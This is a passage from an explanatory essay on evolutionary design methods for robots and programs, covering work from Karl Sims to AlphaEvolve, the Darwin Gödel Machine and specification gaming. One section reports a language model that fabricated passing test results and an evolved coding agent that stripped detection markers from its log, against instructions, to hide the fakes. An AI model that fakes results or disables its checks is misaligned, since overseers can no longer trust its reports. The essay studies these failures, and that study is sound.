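Every node also contained a second graph, the control circuit for that block. Its sensors measured joint angles, contact with other surfaces and the direction of a light. Its neurons could do more than those in most neural networks. Some added or multiplied their inputs, others compared them, and some produced a regular wave without any input. The outputs were forces at the joints, whose maximum strength depended on the thickness of the blocks. When the program copied a leg, it copied the circuit too, so each leg had its own controller. Connections between neighbouring blocks allowed the legs to coordinate, and a group of neurons that belonged to no block could act as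 a central controller.

Sims typically used a population of 300 and kept the best fifth in each generation. The survivors with the highest scores had the most offspring. About 40% of the offspring were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined two parents, either by crossover or by attaching part of one graph to another. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors.

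Sims wrote a different score for each behaviour. The swimming score was speed through simulated water, with extra weight on the last part of the test so that one good push at the start would not be enough. The walking score was horizontal speed. A tall creature could have scored well by falling over, so the program let each creature collapse before the test began. The jumping score was the height of the creature's lowest part. Sims also evolved creatures to follow a light, and scored them by their average speed toward lights in several positions.

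Separate runs often produced completely different solutions. Some swimmers paddled with flippers, some wagged a tail, and others had many segments and swam like snakes. On land, some creatures shuffled, hopped or moved like inchworms. Some of the creatures that followed a light developed fins for steering. Sims also moved a water snake onto land and evolved it further until it could crawl. Selecting for jumping produced less variety. Some creatures scored well by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, which is a problem for anyone who writes a scoring function.

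These results are stronger evidence of invention than AIBO's trot, because nobody had specified a leg, a fin or a stride. The behaviours were still simple, and each creature was good at the one task it was scored on. Sims also did not restrict the encoding to bodies that someone could build.

### The simulation gap

Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack, at Brandeis University, built the robots they evolved. *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (2000) describes machines made of bars, ball joints, motors that lengthen or shorten a bar, and artificial neurons. The machines had no sensors, so they could move in a pattern but could not react to anything.

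Each run started with 200 empty machines. A mutation could change the length of a bar, add or remove a small bar or a neuron, split a bar in two, or connect a neuron to a bar, which turned the bar into a motor. The algorithm did not use crossover. A machine's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during 12 cycles of its neural network.

The first moving machines usually appeared after several tens of generations. To move, a machine needs a network with a changing output and a connection from that network to a bar. Until a machine had both, selection had no differences in movement to act on. A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations. Successful machines typically had about 20 parts.

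A 3D printer then made three of the winning machines in plastic, with the joints already assembled, so people only had to snap in the motors. The distances below are in centimetres. Lipson and Pollack adjusted the distances for the physical machines because they were smaller than the simulated ones.

| Machine | In simulation | Built | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | nearly 100% |
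| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

All three machines moved as the simulation predicted, but two of them travelled much less far than predicted. Lipson and Pollack attributed this mainly to limbs slipping on the real surface, because the simulator modelled friction unrealistically. In simulation the pusher went more than twice as far as the tetrahedron, but on a real floor the tetrahedron went furthest. A search that relies on an inaccurate simulator can therefore discard the better robot.

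The Sony team avoided the gap by running every trial on a real robot. At two minutes a trial, though, Lipson and Pollack's 100,000 evaluations would have taken about 139 days. Most researchers therefore use a simulator and try to limit the effect of its errors.

The simplest remedy is to add small random disturbances, called noise, to the simulation. A design that works only if everything happens exactly as calculated will then score badly. Lipson and Pollack did this, but two of their machines still slipped. Noise helps with small random errors but does not correct a friction model that is wrong in the same way every time.

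Randomised physics deals with that kind of error more directly. The researcher changes the simulator's assumptions from one trial to the next, so that a controller has to work over a range of conditions, which ideally includes the real ones. Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Agile legged locomotion in reconfigurable modular robots*, varied their robots' mass, mass distribution, part shapes, friction and motor properties. Their real robots received commands over WiFi, which causes delays. To imitate this, the simulated robot carried out either the latest command or the one before it, with equal probability. They also added noise to the sensor readings and commands.

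A third remedy is to correct the result with real trials. Hornby and colleagues mention a two-legged robot whose controller learned in simulation and then on the real machine. This approach needs far fewer real trials than a search that starts from scratch. Lipson and Pollack expected that evolution would eventually have to account for how its designs performed in the real world, but their own runs ended when the designs were printed.

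### Bodies that make learning easier

In Sims's work and in Lipson and Pollack's, a creature had to start with a controller that suited its body. A mutation that improved the body could therefore lower the creature's score, because the old controller had not evolved to use the new limb. One solution is to evolve only the body and let each new robot learn to control it.

*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) evolved the bodies of simulated robots on a large scale. Each body had a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, with motors at the joints. Mutations added or removed limbs, changed their length or density, or changed how the joints could move. The left and right sides always matched, which made balancing easier to learn. The encoding could describe about 10^18 bodies.

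A neural network controlled each body. It started with random weights and learned by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and training makes those that lead to more reward more likely. Each body practiced for five million steps, and its fitness score was its average reward near the end. Offspring inherited only their parent's body, not what it had learned.

The population consisted of 576 bodies. To make a new one, the program picked four at random, copied the one with the best score, mutated the copy and trained it. The new body then replaced the oldest in the population. This rule let the program train 288 bodies at once without holding any of them up until the others finished. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

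Gupta and colleagues used three environments: flat ground, rough ground with hills, steps and rubble, and rough ground on which the creature also had to push a box to a target. In all three, the later bodies learned faster. The average amount of practice the 100 best bodies needed to reach a fixed score halved within ten generations. In one example, a body from the eighth generation reached its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time and ended up with twice that score.

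The Baldwin effect is the idea that evolution can gradually make learned behaviour quicker to acquire, without parents passing on what they have learned. Gupta and colleagues consider their result a strong form of it, because they scored each body only on its performance at the end of training, not on how fast it learned. Fast learning was still rewarded indirectly, because all the bodies had the same amount of practice and a faster learner could improve more in that time.

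Gupta and colleagues then gave the ten best bodies from each environment eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope, getting around obstacles and moving a ball, starting with a new random network each time. Bodies that had evolved to push boxes over rough ground did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks, and their advantage was larger with only a fifth of the practice. This is probably because the harder environments favoured bodies that were more stable and used less energy. Such bodies fall over less, and their natural movements leave the controller less to do. Gupta and colleagues found that energy-efficient bodies tended to learn faster, but did not show that efficiency was the cause.

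Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports that the robots' learning delta, their speed after learning minus their speed before, rose steadily over 30 generations as the population shifted toward large bodies with a few long limbs. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots that evolved and learned reached three to four times the speed of robots that only evolved, with the same number of fitness evaluations. Learning takes practice, however, so the same number of evaluations may not take the same amount of computing.

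In Gupta's experiment, selection quickly produced a wider ability to learn, even for tasks that were not part of the score. The improvement was in the body. Selection could not improve the brain, because each network started with random weights and learned by the same fixed method.

### Legs that work alone

The robots that Yu and colleagues trained with randomised physics came from Northwestern University, and PNAS published the work in March 2026. Each robot consists of identical modules that look like two sticks joined by a ball, which contains a motor, a battery and a circuit board. A module is 62 cm long when fully extended. It can rotate around only one axis, but a single module can still roll, turn and jump. Reinforcement learning produced the rolling and turning, while random joint movements were enough for jumping.

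Each module has 18 docking points, and any two points can connect in three orientations. After allowing for collisions and symmetry, two modules can form 435 different robots. Each further module multiplies the number by several hundred, so five modules can form about 10^11 robots. Depending on its position, a module can serve as a leg, a tail or part of a spine.

Accounts of how the team searched these designs conflict. Northwestern University's *These robots are born to run — and never die* attributes the robots to an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best designs, then combined and mutated them to make new ones. In it, Sam Kriegman, who led the study, says, "We simulated the Darwinian process of mutation and selection." But the team's manuscript of 27 February 2026, which has the same title as the PNAS paper, describes Bayesian optimisation.

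The team generated 500,000 random designs and trained a neural network to compress each one into eight numbers. Bayesian optimisation then built a statistical model of how performance varied with those numbers, including how uncertain each prediction was. It used the model to choose a promising set of numbers, which the network turned back into a robot. The program tried 4,096 starting poses for that robot, picked the best, and trained a controller by reinforcement learning. It then added the result to the statistical model and used the updated model to choose the next design.

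This process tries out designs and learns from their scores, but it is not an evolutionary algorithm because it does not keep a population of parents or make mutated copies of them. The robots are therefore not evidence of what evolutionary algorithms can do.

The compression made the search easier, and Yu and colleagues found better designs with it than without it. But it also excluded some designs. The researchers could not find any eight numbers that reproduced a four-legged robot they had designed by hand. When they compressed that robot and decompressed it, the result had a longer spine and only one hind leg.

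The team built three of the designs found by the search, with three, four and five modules. On a flat surface, the robots' speeds ranked in the same order as in simulation, unlike those of Lipson and Pollack's machines. Outdoors, the Northwestern robots crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots, gravel and bricks. They could also turn in mid-air and get back on their feet when someone flipped them over. Their controllers used only internal sensors and, for convenience, ran on a separate computer.

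The damage tests used the hand-designed four-legged robot, which has five modules. In simulation, the team trained separate controllers for the intact robot and for versions that had lost one leg, two legs, or all but one module. They then trained a single network on recordings of all four to choose the next movement from recent sensor readings, without any input specifying which modules were missing. On the real robot, the team removed one hind leg, both hind legs, or all but one module, cutting at places not included in the training. The robot travelled farther with the new controller than with its original one in each of these cases, but showed no significant difference when intact. The search did not design this body, so the resilience came from the modules and the training.

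### Ten simulations

Northwestern University also uses the word "evolve" for an earlier robot from Kriegman's lab, although that robot was designed using gradient descent. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) used a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change to any part of the robot would affect its speed.

The robot started as a soft rectangle, 20 cm by 14 cm, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle in random places. After each simulation, the program worked backward from the final speed to calculate how moving or resizing each hole, and moving each muscle, would change that speed. Then it adjusted all the holes and muscles together. They had soft edges so that the effects of these changes would be gradual. Gradient descent also depends on how the design is encoded. When the researchers tried to adjust the body's individual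 particles directly, the shape did not change and the robot was much slower.

The first robot went from almost no movement to 0.5 body lengths per second in ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Over 100 trials from different random starts, the mean speed was 0.45 body lengths per second. The program consistently produced robots with two or three legs, although neither the starting shape nor the score specified legs.

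Other experiments tested whether body and muscles had to change together. The mean speed was 0.31 body lengths per second when the muscles were fixed in random places and only the shape could change, and 0.08 when only the muscles could change.

Ten random designs, by comparison, produced little or no forward movement. Matthews and colleagues point out that an evolutionary algorithm limited to ten evaluations could do no better, because it would use them all on its first random population. But nobody would run one with so few evaluations. A more telling comparison is with the thousands or millions of simulations that earlier teams used to evolve robots they could build.

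The team built one of the designs in silicone and moved its muscles with compressed air. It travelled significantly farther than a robot with a random design. To narrow the simulation gap, the researchers took the unusual step of changing the physical conditions rather than the simulator, covering the robot and the floor with cornstarch until the friction was more like that in the simulator. They also placed the robot between rails to keep it straight, although it could move without them.

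Matthews and colleagues warn that gradient descent is "inherently a local method", so it is unlikely to find the best design overall. It can stop at a design that no small change would improve. They add that it would fail if only a perfect design had any value, though evolution would do no better in that case, as the search for a hundred ones showed. A more practical limit is that the method may be hard to apply to metal parts and rotating motors. The Northwestern modules have a rotating motor and a fixed set of docking points, and a leg cannot be moved gradually from one dock to another.

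Engineers still design the bodies of most commercial legged robots themselves. In 2026 the robots' gaits come mostly from reinforcement learning, which uses gradient descent to adjust the controller in simulations with randomised physics. Some companies combine this with older methods that calculate each step from a model of the robot's mechanics. Boston Dynamics has described using both on its robot dog, Spot.

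## Improving programs with a language model as the source of mutations

Computer code is hard to evolve by random changes. A mutation that deletes one character from a working program will usually stop it from running, and a program that doesn't run scores zero. Koza avoided this problem by allowing only instructions that always leave a complete circuit, but ordinary programming languages don't have this safeguard.

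A language model has learned from a huge amount of human code, so its edits usually produce programs that run, and they are often changes a programmer might have tried. The model cannot predict whether an edit will raise the score, so testing and selection are still necessary, but far fewer trials go to programs that could not have worked.

The current systems descend from Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023), which evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which evolves files of up to several hundred lines. FunSearch needed millions of proposals from a small model, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands from stronger ones.

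### How AlphaEvolve makes a new program

The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps, running many copies of the loop at once.

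1. It draws a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with several others to serve as inspiration. Novikov and colleagues describe the selection rule only in outline, as a combination of two older ideas. One is MAP-Elites, which sorts designs into categories and keeps the best in each, so that an unusual design can survive without being the best overall. The other is to divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately, so that one early success does not take over everywhere.
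2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. Users can add equations or research papers. A language model can also suggest better instructions, which evolve in a database of their own.
3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a stretch of the existing code exactly and gives the code that should replace it, and the software makes the swap. In the 2025 experiments, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied a large number of ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
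4. The new program goes through tests of rising cost. A quick test removes faulty programs, and the rest must do well at each stage to reach the next. This makes it affordable to spend as much as 100 hours of computing on one good candidate.
5. The program goes into the database with its scores.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the third step with a program that trains an image classifier. In a single reply, the model increases the number of blocks in the network from three to six, adjusts their sizes to match, and switches to a training method less prone to overfitting. Random mutation would be very unlikely to make all these changes at once. Since the model receives several earlier programs, it can also combine their ideas, as crossover does in a genetic algorithm.

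### Forty-eight multiplications

The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they cannot be applied recursively to the blocks of a larger matrix, and most of the reduction in multiplications comes from doing that.

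AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than the methods themselves. Evolution improved the program through 15 mutations, which changed its starting values, the errors it penalised and the noise it added. The score combined the lowest number of multiplications that the program found with the share of its random starts that reached that number. The lowest number rarely improves, and only in whole steps, so including the share gave selection smaller improvements to favour in between. The same approach beat the best known methods for 14 sizes of matrix.

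AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, mostly by evolving search programs in the same way. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some gains were tiny. One bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924, and the number of spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

### Results at Google

| Job | Baseline | Result |
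|---|---|---|
| Choosing a machine for each task in Google's data centres | The rule then in use | Recovers 0.7% of total computing capacity |
| Dividing up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini | A rule designed by experts | 23% faster on average, which cut training time by 1% |
| Calculating attention, a central step in language models | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
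| An arithmetic circuit in an AI chip | A highly optimised design | Fewer bits, same function |

The data-centre problem arises when a machine runs out of one resource, such as memory, while its processors are still partly free. The evolved rule is a formula of a few lines that ranks the machines the scheduler has already found suitable, so even a bad rule could not send a task to a machine unable to run it. AlphaEvolve scored candidates in a simulator that used records of past workloads, and the engineers then tested the winner on recent workloads not used in the scoring. Measurements after Google adopted the rule agreed with the simulator, so the simulation gap was small. Google chose the rule over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug the formula.

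For matrix multiplication, the engineers collected the matrix sizes that occur in practice, used half of them for the score, and kept the other half for a final test. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks. The chip result is the weakest of the four, because standard design software independently found the same unnecessary bits at a later stage of the process.

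A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4% over an already heavily optimised solution, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the developer's own examples, and they do not include comparisons with other search methods given the same amount of computation.

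The time savings also leave out some of the human work. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes the customer responsible for designing the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that the experts it studied spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### A processor that exists in simulation

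In November 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Frostbite, a processor that it says AI agents designed largely on their own. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) outlines the process. People chose 25 test programs and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. The agents read research papers, built simple prototypes and wrote a 141-page specification. The team deleted the specification after the first circuit design showed that many of its numbers were physically impossible. Large groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested each one on a fast software model of the whole chip.

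On average, a cluster of four Frostbite tiles was 4.59 times as efficient as a conventional core. It was 6.02 times as efficient on the ten programs used for tuning and 3.83 times on the other 15, so part of the gain was specific to the tuning programs. The conventional core was a simple one, of the kind that phones use for background tasks, and nobody has built the Frostbite chip yet. The agents proposed and tested variations, but TechSpot does not describe a population or a rule for choosing parents, so Frostbite is better evidence for the value of informed proposals than for evolution.

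### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs for other people. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar process to a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

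The search started from one agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. In each iteration, OpenAI's o1 model read the records of a task that the parent agent had failed and proposed one general improvement. The parent made the change in a copy of its own code. The new agent tried ten programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it tried 50 more, and the most promising agents then tried another 140.

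Every agent that could still edit code joined a permanent archive, however poor its score. The chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

| 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n) |

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of working children. With no children, an agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has ten children, the untried one is slightly more likely to be chosen. A weak agent therefore always has some chance, and this proved useful. The ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their own parents.

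The first agent solved 20% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best SWE-bench agent could replace a chosen piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and it made several attempts at a task and picked the best.

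Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores for these versions come from a 50-task sample, on which the full system reached 38%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always uses the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
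| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better edits, accounts for a smaller part of the gain. On SWE-bench, the system still gained 19 of the 30 percentage points when the original agent made every edit. Three repeats of the full system on Polyglot gave similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues did not report repeats of the reduced versions, so the smaller differences are less certain.

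Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits and solved the SWE-bench tasks, and no iteration changed the language models' weights. The search improved the tools and working methods around the model, much as Gupta's experiment improved robot bodies while every brain started from scratch. The SWE-bench agent kept its advantage when the researchers substituted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with 19% for the first agent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, lost most of its advantage with either Claude model, beating the first agent by less than 1.5 percentage points, so most of its improvements seem to have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini.

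*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their whole line of descendants. Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications, a procedure that was fixed in the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Tests that never ran

When a task's history grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed and described what each had checked, although none had run. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for an agent design that would prevent this.

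The agent's software put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the model imitated a log entry, it copied the markers into its own text, where a hidden program could detect them. An agent earned one point if the program detected no fakes and another if the agent actually used tools every time.

One agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting results from the text when no tool had run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the detection code.

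### How much of the gain comes from evolution?

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed on two problems, matrix multiplication and the spheres in 11 dimensions. In the version without evolution, the language model received the same starting program every time, so it could not build on earlier results. This version did clearly worse on both problems. A version that used only a small language model also did clearly worse on matrix multiplication.

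The second result bears on whether evolution could produce higher intelligence. AlphaEvolve gets better as its language model gets better, and the model's ability came from gradient descent on human writing, not from the evolutionary search. These systems show that selection can make good use of existing intelligence, but they are much weaker evidence that it can create intelligence.

The version without evolution is also a weak baseline, because there are simpler ways than evolution to reuse earlier results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests two simple methods. Plain sampling has a model write many separate programs and takes the best. Sampling in rounds also shows the model a random selection of the programs from the previous round that ran without errors. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until the final choice.

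They compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 per problem and used models from the same family. Sampling in rounds equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine, and plain sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve comes from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni was an intern, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. Three of the problems show how much the results varied.

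| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sampling in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bound in Fourier analysis (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

On the sphere problem, all three $20 methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. Gideoni and colleagues note that a language model's first answers to this problem tend to be poor and that repeated improvement should help. The comparison does not show whether evolution, money or guidance made the difference. With 50 programs per method, both kinds of sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems.

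*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, writing programs that allocate a mobile network's capacity. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 64 proposals from the same small model per run. Plain sampling gained little after the first few proposals, while all the evolutionary versions kept improving. Evolution probably helps most when a model's first attempts are well below what is possible and their scores can be used to choose which ones to build on. When the model can reach a near-optimal answer in a few tries, selection can add little.

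Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems, with 100 iterations per run. The winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the iterations were spent on branches that did not lead to it. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same branch. The most common edits adjusted numbers in the code, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

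Adjusting a program's constants does not require a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned their constants by Bayesian optimisation, with 24 trials for each program. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the entire run. In one case, the run's best program scored 0.521, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning. The language model had found a useful structure early, and a standard method could then have made most of the remaining improvement at lower cost.

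Human preparation can matter more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result for the circle problem in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. For the bound in Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve and the three cheaper methods all improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both kinds of sampling reached 0.3482.

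## Writing a score that the search cannot cheat

Much of that human preparation goes into the fitness score. If the score is poorly written, the winning design may score well without having the ability the designer wanted, or the search may stop improving while its designs are still bad.

### High scores without the ability

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolved designs surprised them. For example, Karl Sims's first winners in a walking test were tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further, so he let his creatures collapse before the test began.

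Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work, had similar trouble with jumping. His first score was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity, and some of the winners were towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then did almost ten times better than before. Krcah watched them and saw that each was a few large blocks on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Sims's own jumping score, the height of whatever part was lowest at the time, would have rewarded this trick very little.

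In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repaired version always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave that candidate and all the others perfect scores.

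The case most relevant to intelligence is an experiment on learning, run by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune. Simulated agents met a series of objects and had to learn from reward and punishment which were food and which were poison. The team changed which objects were food every generation so that agents could not inherit the answers. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so an agent could get everything right without learning anything about the objects, by doing the opposite of what it had done last time. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

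### Why selection finds the gaps

Selection uses only the score, so a creature that jumps and one that somersaults are equally likely to become parents if they score the same. Tricks like the somersault are also often easier to evolve. A real jump needs joints, forces and timing that work together, while a somersaulting tower needs only mutations that make it taller, each of which raises the score a little.

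Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive toward a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently left and right, but many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning. Watson and Ficici found that a huge share of the possible genomes produced spinning, while few had the delicate balance that the textbook solution needed. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and sturdier than the textbook one. But when the common solution to a task is a trick, the search will tend to find the trick.

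Running more trials makes the problem worse. Suppose one new design in a million triggers a bug in the simulator. A run of 250,000 trials, like Thompson's, has about a 22% chance of hitting the bug, and a run of ten million is almost certain to. The design that triggers it then scores so well that its descendants take over the population.

Designers also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. One evolved lens system was twice as good as solutions that an earlier paper had identified as probably optimal, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

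### Checking the winner

No single check catches all of these faults.

| Check | A fault it would reveal | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases that the search never used | Relying on the order of food and poison, if the new cases vary it | The empty list, which passes any test of order |
| A second simulator, written separately | The overflow in the braking force | An unrealistic assumption that both simulators share |
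| A physical trial | The simulation gap, such as limbs that slip on a real floor | Dependence on one chip, as in Thompson's circuit, unless the trial uses another chip |
| Inspecting the winner | Krcah's somersault | A fault in a design that nobody understands |

Inspection takes little effort, and Lehman and colleagues recommend doing it regularly during a run. A suspicious result isn't always a trick, though. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a solution to a logic problem, but the solution seemed to have too few rules to work. They tested it on every possible case, expecting to find a bug, and it was right every time. It relied on the order in which the software applied the rules.

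A check loses its value if it becomes part of the selection. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

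Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform these only some of the time, so some organisms passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The coding agent that hid its faked test records by removing the markers from its log is a more recent case of the same problem. At least one check should therefore have no influence on which designs survive.

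Sometimes the search finds a new flaw after each repair. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but gave up on the collaboration when the next winning arrangement broke a different physical law.

### When the score stops rising

A stalled run is easy to recognise, because the best score stays flat generation after generation. It is harder to tell why.

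The population may have become too uniform. Selection copies the winners, their descendants replace the rest, and crossover then swaps identical pieces, like the zeros in the fourth place of the eight-bit strings. Weaker selection delays this but also slows progress. A uniform population can still improve through mutation, as Thompson's did, but the search stalls when mutation alone can't reach the next improvement.

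The usual remedy is to make each design compete mainly with similar ones, so that an unusual new design has time to improve. With neural networks, it can be hard to tell which designs are similar, because two networks with completely different weights may behave the same way.

Selection can even remove the source of new variation. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which the genome controlled its own mutation rate. Researchers expected this to help, but the rate fell to zero. Most mutations do harm, so parents that made exact copies of themselves had better offspring in the short term.

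The other common cause is a deceptive score, which falls as designs move toward the goal or rises as they move toward a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers outward, so you have to push them further in before you can get them out. More variety may not help, because selection keeps removing the designs that have started down the right path.

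### Rewarding what is new

Lehman and Stanley tested the radical remedy of no longer rewarding progress toward the goal. They tried to evolve a neural network that could drive a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the goal. They used NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections.

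One version gave a robot a higher score the closer it finished to the goal. Another, called novelty search, gave a higher score the further the robot finished from where other robots had finished. This score was the average distance to the nearest of those places, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual when they first appeared. The goal did not affect the score, and the program checked whether a robot had reached it only to know when to stop. A third version selected parents at random.

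The medium maze had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, a robot had to go through areas that scored much worse to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley also opened up the hard maze by removing two of its outer walls.

| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
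| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

On the hard maze, rewarding robots for closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random, and the robots rewarded this way collected in the dead ends. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for reaching a dead end once enough others had finished there, so they could score well only by going somewhere else.

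The last row shows the main limitation of novelty search. With the walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, so it didn't need to learn to follow corridors. Novelty search works when there are few ways to behave differently and most of them involve learning something useful.

It also depends on how the researcher describes behaviour. Lehman and Stanley used the robot's final position, which helps a lot when the goal is a position. When they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 of 40, because places in different parts of the maze then counted as the same.

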